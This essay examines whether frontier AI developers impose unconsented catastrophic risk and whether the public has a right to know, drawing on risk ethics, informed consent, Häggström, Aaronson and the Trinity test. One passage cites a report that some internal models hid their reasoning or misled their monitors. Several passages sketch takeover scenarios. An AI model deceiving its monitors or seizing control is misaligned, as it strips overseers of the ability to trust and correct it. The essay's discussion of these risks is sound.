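# Unconsented Risk and the Public's Right to Know About AI Dangers

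## The argument from unconsented risk to a right to know

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are usually called frontier developers. Some of their leaders and employees say the technology could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. They keep building it, and they have not asked the rest of the world for permission. The argument from unconsented risk starts here and concludes that people who face a danger this large have a right to know about it, and that whoever holds the information has a duty to disclose it. It does not demand that the developers stop.

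The warnings are public. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top US laboratories, signed a statement asking the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to *Doomsday tech*, an AFP explainer published by Prothom Alo. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told world leaders in September 2026 that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it. Earlier that month, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, Evan Hubinger replied publicly that he "earnestly" believed AI could kill all humans. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning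 a superintelligence. Newport quotes the exchange in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. When the New York City Council questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on October 5, the companies could not say how large the risk was, as Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

So the public knows that some insiders are afraid. It knows much less about what they have seen that frightens them.

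### The six steps

Writers on AI usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The development of advanced AI exposes the public to a catastrophic risk: a chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk on other people without their consent needs a justification. (To impose a risk is to act so that others face a chance of harm they did not choose.)
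3. Nobody can obtain the individual consent of everyone exposed.
4. The people exposed still have a claim to accurate information about the risk.
5. Those who hold that information must disclose it.
6. Where they fail to, the public's acceptance of AI development does not make that development legitimate.

Steps 1 and 3 are factual claims. Step 3 is fairly uncontroversial, since eight billion people, including infants, could not each give consent. Step 1 is much more contentious, because many informed people think the catastrophic risk is speculative or invented.

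Step 2 is a cautious moral claim. It requires a justification but leaves open whether a good one exists. Developers already behave as if they accept it. Anthropic this year dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. According to AFP, it argued that pausing alone would hand the industry to less cautious rivals. Whether or not that reason is good, Anthropic's decision to offer it concedes that a justification is needed.

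The main difficulty is with steps 4 and 5, which are also moral claims, because neither follows from the steps before it. If nobody can ask the people exposed for their consent, one could conclude that developers must not run the risk at all, or that governments should decide on everyone's behalf and keep the details secret. Concluding instead that these people must be told about the risk requires a further principle, such as that people who cannot be given everything consent requires should be given as much of it as possible. Step 5 needs its own support because a right must be held against somebody. The public's right to the truth about a model might be held against the company that trained it, a regulator, or the engineer who ran the test and signed a confidentiality agreement. Showing that the company owes disclosure does not show that the engineer does. Step 5 also makes the factual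 assumption that somebody has information worth disclosing.

Step 6 is a claim in political philosophy about democratic legitimacy. A decision has democratic legitimacy when it was rightfully made because the people subject to it had a fair say. Citizens can accept AI development by electing governments that permit it, by buying the products, or by not objecting. According to step 6, this acceptance doesn't count for much while they lack the facts. Information is therefore necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient, since a fully informed public could still have had no say.

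### Informed consent

Steps 2 to 4 are modeled on informed consent in medicine and in research on human beings. Ethicists commonly break informed consent into five elements. The person must be able to make the decision (competence). Someone must tell them about the procedure, its risks and the alternatives (disclosure), and they must understand what they hear (understanding). Nobody may force or threaten them (voluntariness). Finally, they must give permission (authorization), by a signature or an equivalent act, such as holding out an arm for the needle.

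For most of its history, medicine did not require informed consent. An ancient Hippocratic text, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*, tells the physician to conceal most things from the patient. Research ethics changed with the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi doctors' experiments on human beings. The Code makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also requires that subjects know and understand enough to make an "understanding and enlightened decision", so consent from someone the researchers kept uninformed does not meet the standard. In ordinary clinical care, informed consent became the dominant doctrine over the twentieth century, and from the 1970s bioethicists such as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based it mainly on the patient's autonomy.

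The doctrine of informed consent gives a patient a veto. A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that every doctor recommends, and the doctors must respect the refusal even if the patient dies. Most elements of the doctrine fail when applied to AI. No procedure lets a person authorize or refuse the development of superintelligence, and refusing would not protect the person who refused, since extinction would kill objectors along with everyone else. Voluntariness also means little when a person cannot escape the risk. Developers could still disclose the risks to a very large number of people, who might then partly understand them, and step 4 rests on this observation. In the clinic, though, disclosure helps a patient make a decision. The public has no such decision to make about superintelligence, so a defender of step 4 needs to explain what the information is for.

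The same encyclopedia entry supports both sides. Governments change traffic rules in ways that affect accident rates on a large scale, and hardly anyone thinks they need each citizen's consent, so a policy isn't wrong merely because individuals haven't consented to it. But the need for robust consent tends to grow as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential and more controversial, and as the person performing it has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. If the developers' own warnings are right, advanced AI ranks high on all of these criteria. However, the criteria were written for doctors and researchers who do something to a particular person's body, so applying them to a company training a model requires an argument beyond the resemblance between the cases.

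Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, called humanity a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). The comparison fits because AI companies do not know how the experiment will end and the public never agreed to take part. It fits less well as a description of motive, since researchers expose subjects in order to learn from what happens to them, whereas for an AI company the danger to the public is a side effect of making a product.

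### Who has made the argument about AI

The closest thing to an official statement of this argument came from William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its technical staff. On September 17, 2024, he told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that if any organization builds technology that imposes significant risks on everyone, "the public and the ..." in deciding how to avoid or reduce those risks. He added that this was true before AI, treating AI as one instance of a general principle about imposing risk (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

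He asked for the public to have a part in deciding how to limit the risks, which is less than consent, and did not claim that it should decide whether anyone builds the technology at all. His practical requests were about information. He wanted independent testing before and after a model's release, with developers required to share the results, and a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who report problems. He attached to his testimony the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he had signed with other current and former employees.

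OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously, but Saunders told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have exploited weaknesses to get past the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is one former employee's account, but if it is accurate, it is the kind of fact step 5 concerns, because it bears on everyone's safety and only insiders could see it.

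Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told AFP at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this a "total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Bengio has used the same image, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

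Russell did not mention consent, but his remark shocks because a player of Russian roulette normally chooses to risk his own life, and here other people's lives are at risk. His criticism, however, was aimed at governments. He believes that each of the chief executives would like to disarm but that none can do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would throw the executive out. On this view, governments are at fault because they could stop all the companies at once. This supports steps 1 and 2 of the argument, but it gives little support to the claim that companies or their employees must disclose what they know. Someone could agree with Russell entirely and still want regulation to be conducted in private.

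Truthdig's opinion essay *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the consent argument most openly, charging that the companies are building superintelligence "without the permission or consent of the people". It recalls a 2016 interview in which Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. No such board exists. The essay also concludes that a company which respected the public's wishes would shut its research down. This claim is much stronger than a right to know, and the support for it is weaker. The essay relies on polls such as a Pew survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but that concern doesn't establish what people think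 about superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström's position is somewhere between those of Saunders and Truthdig. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he gives up on individual vetoes but still wants collective consent from a well-informed electorate.

### Whether the risk is real

In the feared catastrophe, a system more capable than people has goals that conflict with theirs and treats them as an obstacle. Russell told AFP that such a system might spread new pathogens or talk people into a nuclear war, but stressed that he did not mean today's models. Step 1 is therefore largely about machines that nobody has built, so no past cases can settle how likely the outcome is. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga said that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are.

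Hussein Abbass, a sceptic and computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage estimates of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation remains controllable. Other sceptics note that OpenAI and Anthropic expect to sell shares to the public soon, and that warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Others complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses and discriminatory software.

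However, a fair number of experts are worried about AI, though this doesn't prove the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected structured guesses from 272 experts, who gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. They placed the main responsibility on developers and governments and judged the public most vulnerable. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though they may have had reasons other than the risk of extinction.

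The argument needs less certainty than the dispute over AI risk suggests, but it does need a credible chance of disaster, because a bare logical possibility gives nobody a claim to anything. If the chance is credible, people can have a right to accurate information even when the risk is poorly understood, because an honest report would include that fact. Similarly, ethicists generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to a treatment whose side effects science has not yet discovered.

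Newport, a computer scientist, rejects the strong form of step 1 but still condemns the companies. He does not believe that agents driven by language models can become superintelligent on their own. He expects serious harm, though, from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and without the usual restraints. He also finds it outrageous that people who sincerely believe they may kill everyone carry on anyway. His complaint is partly about the developers' beliefs, which matter morally even if they are mistaken. But that part of it gives the public less reason to demand test results, because a false belief about extinction is not evidence of a danger.

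The strongest objection to the case for disclosure comes from a Washington Post editorial excerpted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* The Post argued that people who work on AI have no "special knowledge" of what machines that do not yet exist will become. If so, step 5 has nothing to apply to. This seems right about forecasts, and an insider's estimate for 2035 may deserve no more deference than anyone else's. But insiders also know about existing machines that the public cannot examine. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. The report relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check it. The underlying test results would be as useful to people who suspect the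 warnings are salesmanship as to people who are frightened by them.

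## When exposing others to risk without asking wrongs them

Step 2 of the argument is that anyone who imposes a catastrophic risk on people without their consent needs a justification. Häggström illustrates the intuition with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nobody sane would agree. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.

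Häggström sees three differences between the cases and thinks that all of them oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model ends in catastrophe. The taxi carries four people, while the planet carries eight billion. And the driver asked for permission. The difference in stakes is a weaker argument than it looks because, as he acknowledges, the possible benefits of AI are also vastly greater than saving five minutes. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death, jumping the bridge might be the right decision. The point about permission is more serious, but exposing people to risk without their permission can't always be wrong, since every driver endangers strangers without asking them.

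### The paralysis problem

If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any risk of harm, driving would violate the rights of everyone near the road, because each trip carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. Cooking with gas in an apartment building would violate the neighbors' rights. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis" in a literature survey listed on PhilArchive. A right that only actual injury could violate would be just as hard to believe. Most people think it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, standard moral theories struggle to explain the difference or to locate the line. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be for imposing it not to be a violation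 itself.

One way out is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, sum the results and choose the action with the best total. This method easily permits driving, but the total leaves out who bears the risk. A factory that might poison the village downstream is acceptable on this method if its customers gain enough, even if no villager buys its product. The method also makes running a serious danger for your own profit morally the same as making someone else run it for your profit.

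*Risk Ethics* adopts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between two extreme principles. Under the collectivist principle, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the benefit to that person or to others outweighs it. Under the individualist principle, the benefit to the person exposed must outweigh it. Followed without limit, the collectivist principle would let people sacrifice individuals for the benefit of others, while the individualist principle would let a small minority block almost anything. Most philosophical work on the subject looks for a position between the two.

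### Risks that come to nothing

Some philosophers doubt that exposing someone to a risk can by itself wrong them. They question whether the driver has wronged his passengers if he jumps the bridge and lands safely.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that risks are not harms, and Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reconstructs his argument with an example. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work will develop severe lung disease. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the traits that will make him ill or lacks them. The 25% risk we would naturally assign to each man then describes the whole group and everyone's ignorance about its members, and it adds nothing to what happens to any one man. Perry still thinks that imposing risks can infringe rights, because people have an interest in their basic interests being safe, in addition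 to their interest in not being hurt.

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy. In *The moral significance of risking* he says that imposing a risk affects an autonomy interest that is "nonmaterial", so it can be at stake even when nobody is injured. He draws on Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous person needs a variety of options. According to *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, Oberdiek's 2017 version holds that risk takes away safe options, and that the evidence available to a reasonable person determines how large the risk is. Someone who lays traps where you might walk leaves you fewer safe paths, even if you never step on one. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, was not persuaded. If a risk never materializes and you never hear of it, it is hard to see which option you have lost.

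Oberdiek's account fits extinction from AI unusually well, because no one can avoid an extinction the way a walker can go around a field of traps. The reviewer's objection is also weaker here, since the people running AI companies have announced the danger. A twenty-five-year-old who believes them may save less for old age or decide against having children, and the risk has then altered her life even if it never materializes.

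The view that only outcomes matter is also impractical, because it can't guide people who must decide before they know the outcome. *Risk Ethics* describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, although the chance of collapse is 50%. If the bridge happens to hold, a strict outcome view implies that he acted rightly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that Häggström wrote, and humanity survived. That doesn't show the decision was acceptable, just as a safe landing wouldn't show that the taxi driver acted acceptably.

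### Thresholds and Häggström's arithmetic

The simplest answer to the paralysis problem is a threshold: below some probability a risk violates nobody's rights, and above it, it does. Häggström thinks a line must exist somewhere. If GPT-5 had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization he would not object, because he reckons that crossing a street already carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. (A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.)

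Häggström hesitates over a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't declare it forbidden on that calculation alone. Like Pascal's Wager, the calculation combines a tiny probability with an enormous loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on whether such calculations are a sound guide to action. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ potential future people, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström considers this a detour because he thinks the people alive now are in danger.

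The 8,000 expected deaths come from a one-in-a-million chance of death for each person, which is about the risk of a car journey of a few hundred kilometers. Each person might dismiss that risk, although a planner adding up the total would be horrified. At higher probabilities, both would take the risk seriously. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and hardly anyone would dismiss the 1-in-50 chance of being killed that every person on Earth would face.

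Häggström's more useful calculation is about repeated releases. If a company may accept a 2% chance of extinction for one model, it may presumably accept it again for the next, and its competitors may do the same. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below one half after 35 releases, when it is about 49% and humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Together, the large developers could release 35 models in a few years.

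This assumes that each release is an independent gamble, which is doubtful. If the danger depends mainly on one underlying fact, such as whether present training methods can produce an obedient superintelligence, then surviving ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh is safe, though weak evidence if the later models are much more capable. The total risk would then grow more slowly. Even so, a limit has to apply to the whole series. To keep the total risk of 35 independent releases down to 2%, each could carry no more than about 0.06%.

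Philosophers raise two objections to thresholds. *Risk Ethics* reports that nobody has found a credible way to derive one. It also seems wrong to set one without considering the benefits, since people reasonably tolerate more danger from an ambulance than from a street race. Holm (2016) concluded in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that the paralysis problem seems to defeat the idea of a right against risk unless someone gives an adequate account of the threshold.

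With AI, nobody knows which side of a threshold the risk falls on. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert survey described earlier, gives some indication. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. The paper adds that most established frameworks for managing risk would class a probability that high as intolerable. But its definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is nowhere near extinction. The experts are clearly alarmed, but their estimates can't stand in for the probability in Häggström's calculation. Häggström himself puts the current risk of extinction in double digits, as a personal judgment, and argues that developers should have to show beforehand that the risk is small.

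### Paying for the risk

Another answer is that people have a right against risk, but infringing it is sometimes permissible. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin infringes the owner's property right, but she has done nothing wrong if she pays for the window. Nozick explored whether people could likewise do dangerous things if they compensated those who were worse off as a result. Holm thinks this strategy also faces serious practical problems, and some are easy to imagine. A driver who owed compensation for every risk she imposed, and not just for every accident, would owe a fraction of a cent to each pedestrian she passed and would never find them all.

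With extinction the difficulty is much worse, because everyone who might claim or pay compensation would be dead, so any payment would have to be made in advance. Suppose the price of a life is $10 million, somewhat below the figures US agencies use to judge safety rules. A one-in-a-million risk then costs $10 a head, or $80 billion for the whole world, which a rich industry could conceivably raise. A 2% risk costs $200,000 a head, or $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output. No company could pay that much, and even if one could, people who would refuse the bargain at any price would be forced to accept it.

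Compensation works better for the smaller disasters that AI might cause. Someone who loses her savings in an AI-assisted fraud, for example, is still alive and can sue.

### Fair exchange

Hansson's own proposal best explains why driving is acceptable. Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is defeasible, so sufficiently good reasons can override it. Such reasons exist when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they can all get to work. Pedestrians who never drive also benefit, because ambulances and groceries reach them by road.

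Extinction risk from AI does badly on this test. It isn't reciprocal, because a few companies endanger everyone and nobody else imposes a comparable risk on them. The companies' leaders would die too, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but they chose to take the risk. The benefits reach many people, but very unevenly. A subsistence farmer who has never used a chatbot faces the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco and can expect a far smaller share of the gains. People also can't avoid the risk by refusing to use AI.

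The MIT experts judged that the public is most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments are most responsible for them, which points to the same mismatch. The researchers defined vulnerability as how much a group interacts with or depends on AI and how badly it could be hurt. They defined responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the skills and resources to do so, and a part in causing the harm.

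The researchers point out that such a mismatch is not damning by itself. Airline passengers don't build the aircraft and patients don't make their pills, but compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability make up for the imbalance in those industries. The researchers call the equivalents for AI "nascent or absent". So AI development fails Hansson's test today partly because of problems that legislators could fix. They could enforce limits on risk and spread the gains more widely, but they could not let people who object opt out of the risk.

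Steigleder reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He grants each person a right not to face relevant harm from others without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to act in ways that impose some risk. To reconcile these rights, he asks what would happen if a type of risk were forbidden or permitted to everybody. If forbidding it would unduly restrict people's freedom, it is a risk to freedom, and people may generally run it. If permitting it would unduly damage people's well-being, it is a risk to well-being, and whoever imposes it needs a sufficient reason. A ban on training superintelligent systems would leave nearly everyone's daily freedom unchanged, so the catastrophic risk is a risk to well-being, and the developers must give a sufficient reason for imposing it.

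### Each person's prospects

Contractualists hold that an action is right only if everyone affected could agree to the principle behind it. Requiring actual agreement would give every person a veto and bring a complex society to a halt, so contractualists ask what people could reasonably accept. For risk, the important choice is when to ask this question.

Johann Frick, a contractualist philosopher, argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine will kill a handful of the children who receive it, though nobody can tell which ones, and protect the rest from a much deadlier disease. Afterward, the parents of the children who died have a terrible complaint. But beforehand, every child had a better chance of living with the vaccine than without it, so the doctors could justify the program to each family individually. On this view, benefits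 to different people are not added together, so a tiny gain for each of a billion people cannot outweigh a terrible prospect for one.

This is the most favorable theory for AI developers that still takes individuals seriously. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas a vaccine's side effects harm a few people for the benefit of many. If advanced AI would also cure diseases and make people richer, each person's prospects might improve overall, provided the probability of extinction was low enough. But the balance would differ from person to person. A patient with a terminal illness might sensibly accept a 2% chance of extinction for a decent chance of a cure. A healthy child in a safe country has more years to lose and less to gain. Frick's test requires that the risk be justifiable to the child as well, so a benefit to the patient isn't enough.

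Frick's test also omits the loss of all future generations. A person's prospects include her own death and perhaps her family's, but not that loss. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths will find the test too lenient.

### The Trinity test

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a decision like Altman's. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel by train to see his colleague Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly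 unlikely". In an interview decades later, he recalled that "maybe eight physicists or so" had been in the original group (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). The bomb went off in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Häggström compares this episode with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The physicists' report found ignition very unlikely but called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. OpenAI's technical report judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and acquiring resources on its own, and also called for more research. In both cases the work went ahead. The comparison is inexact, because Teller and two colleagues wrote their report in 1946, the year after the test. According to Bethe, the question was settled before the explosion.

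The procedural parallel is close. A handful of experts judged in secret a risk to everyone on Earth, and they went ahead partly because of a rival. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had no choice, since German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler. The test still took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

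Compton may have had a threshold for acceptable risk. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million. With a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945, that limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure that troubles Häggström. Bethe maintained that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition, so the threshold may be Buck's invention.

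The parallel with Trinity fails on the size of the risk and on how well anyone understood it. Physicists could calculate whether nitrogen would burn, and they found that a fireball loses energy to radiation faster than fusion can supply it. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligent machine. AI developers' own estimates of the risk are also far higher than any the physicists considered. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at 10 to 25 percent, according to Häggström. Trinity is therefore good evidence that experts will gamble with everyone's lives without asking, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the AI gamble is.

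*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that when an expert tells a layperson something is safe, the largest part of the risk may be that the expert is mistaken. Bethe was certain, but someone in New Mexico who had heard of the question could only have wondered how often physicists who are certain turn out to be wrong. Even Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the Oak Ridge measurements, later noted that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered.

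### The case for going ahead anyway

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the objection about consent in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. To those who ask who gave AI companies the right to release their models, he replied that one could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or cars. He also asked by what right anyone would take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. He has a point, since a ban would also bind people without their individual consent, including patients who hope that AI will find a cure. Still, nobody expected the printing press to cause human extinction, and withholding a possible benefit from people is usually less serious than exposing them to a possible death.

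In the same post, Aaronson introduced the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He candidly admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02. But Faust pledged only his own soul, and Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk for the sake of knowledge gives him no authority to impose it on people who would rather live in ignorance.

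A few weeks later, Aaronson made a better argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He wrote that even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war or a collapsing climate, far above 2%. He put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at a similar or higher figure. He favored proceeding "with extreme caution". People who reject the Faust parameter can accept this argument because it is based on everyone's own survival. If AI lowers the total danger, it improves each person's prospects, and Frick's test could permit it.

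Whether people come out ahead depends on how much risk AI adds and how much it removes. Say the background risk without AI is 10% this century. If AI adds an independent 2% risk, people come out ahead only if it also cuts the background risk to below about 8.2%, a reduction of nearly a fifth, which is imaginable. If AI adds 10%, the lower end of Amodei's range, it would have to eliminate the background risk entirely to break even, and if it adds 25%, no reduction would be enough. These calculations count only survival, ignoring longer or richer lives, and assume that the alternative is never building advanced AI. The realistic alternative is to build it later, after more work on safety, so anyone defending building it now has to show that the extra years of exposure to war and disease would be worse than the added risk of building it sooner.

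Aaronson also warns that caution can kill. He says the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but made reactors so expensive that it became more dependent on fossil fuels. How much the activists caused this is debatable, but it is a real example of people considering the risks of a technology and forgetting the risks of going without it.

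Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on the grounds that stopping alone would leave the industry to less careful companies. A version of this argument is reasonable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful developer stays out of the race and 10% if it takes part. Its participation then makes everyone on Earth safer, even though it asked for nobody's consent and is building the dangerous technology itself.

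The weakness is that the company itself supplies the estimate. Häggström recounts that the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company could tell itself that it was the responsible one, and the result was four companies racing instead of one. He also thinks that "someone else will do it" reasoning, combined with commercial pressure, amounts to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Even where the reasoning is sound, it justifies only taking part in a race that nobody can stop. It gives a company no reason to resist a binding rule that slows every competitor at once, and a company that resisted such a rule would lose this excuse.

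## Whether billions of people can consent to a shared risk

A company that believes its participation makes everyone safer has a reason to go ahead, but nobody outside the company has given it permission. Häggström writes that at first glance it seems immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. He then backs away from this view, partly because of a 2006 argument by Hansson, who proposed the fair-exchange test. Writers on engineering, land-use planning and business ethics had tried to borrow informed consent from medicine. Hansson argued that these attempts fail when a decision deals with people as a group, as most large projects do.

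### Why informed consent does not scale

Part of the problem is identifying whom to ask. A surgeon needs consent from one patient, but a chemical plant could affect its neighbors, people downwind, people who fish in the river and people who will move to the town next year. Hansson argues that nobody can define such a group precisely enough to ask everyone in it. The people at risk are easier to identify in the case of extinction, because they include everyone alive. Smaller AI disasters are more like the chemical plant. If criminals use an AI system to shut down hospitals, nobody can say beforehand which patients will suffer.

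Informed consent also gives each person a veto. Suppose that one person in ten thousand would refuse to accept the risks of advanced AI, and that people decide independently. In a village of a thousand people, there is a 90% chance that nobody refuses. Among 8 billion people, about 800,000 would refuse. Even if only one person in a billion would refuse, we should expect eight refusals, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 3,000. So the whole planet would practically never agree unanimously, however good the proposal. Häggström concludes that a universal veto would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people. Hansson doesn't count anything weaker than an individual veto as informed consent, because it would leave people unable to opt out.

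Giving everyone a veto doesn't reliably favor caution. If a ban on superintelligence needed everyone's agreement, 800,000 enthusiasts could block it. A unanimity rule therefore needs a default for when people disagree. In medicine, the default is to leave the patient's body alone. One can argue that the default for AI should be to leave the world as it is, since developers are introducing the danger, but that argument rests on a judgment about who should bear the burden of justification and doesn't follow from the idea of consent.

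Hansson gives the most weight to a different objection, that asking for consent invites people only to accept or reject a finished proposal. In this view, they ought to take part in the whole decision, including working out the alternatives. If a form asked the public to approve the release of a new model, the company would already have chosen a general-purpose system over a narrow one for designing drugs, and decided how fast to build it and who would supervise the work. Someone who preferred the narrow system could only approve or reject the release.

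Disagreement about purpose matters more for technology than for medicine, as Asveld (2006) explains in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*. Patients asked to sign a consent form have mostly accepted the goal of getting well, and the form protects them from deception and coercion. People do disagree about what a technology is for. Asveld cites Dutch campaigners who opposed third-generation phone masts as "games-antennas for addicted consumers" because the older masts already carried calls and messages. AI developers promise both cures for diseases and the automation of office work, and someone could reasonably accept a risk for the first but not the second.

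Asveld also separates estimating a risk from evaluating it. A doctor says how often an operation goes wrong, and the patient decides whether it is worth the risk. This works in medicine because treatments are tested under controlled conditions and their risks are described in fairly uniform terms. With a new technology, the estimate depends on disputed assumptions, so a layperson who says no may be disputing the estimate. Asveld observes that lay opinion about technology therefore counts only as advice, while a patient's refusal is binding. She recommends more public debate than medicine needs but would give each individual less power to decide.

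She argues for limiting the individual's authority partly because trained people usually estimate risks better than untrained people. This is a weak reason for catastrophic AI risk. Some computer scientists dismiss the danger altogether and others put its probability above 10%, so a citizen who defers to experts still has to choose which ones to believe.

### Silence and subscriptions

When not everyone can give explicit consent, philosophers have looked for something weaker that might take its place. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consent* (1998) distinguishes actual from hypothetical consent, and personal from impersonal consent, where a majority of a person's fellow citizens, or even her ancestors, have agreed. Personal consent can be tacit, when someone agrees without saying so.

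Silence can amount to consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving next week's session to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, everybody has agreed to Tuesday. The philosopher A. John Simmons used a similar example to work out when silence counts. People must know that they are being asked, they need a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and the consequences of objecting must not be too severe. AI development fails these conditions almost completely. Nobody has asked the world whether it objects and set a date for replies. A farmer in rural Bolivia who has never complained about OpenAI may never have heard of it. Many people have objected, and development has continued. If objections change nothing, we can't treat everyone else's silence as agreement.

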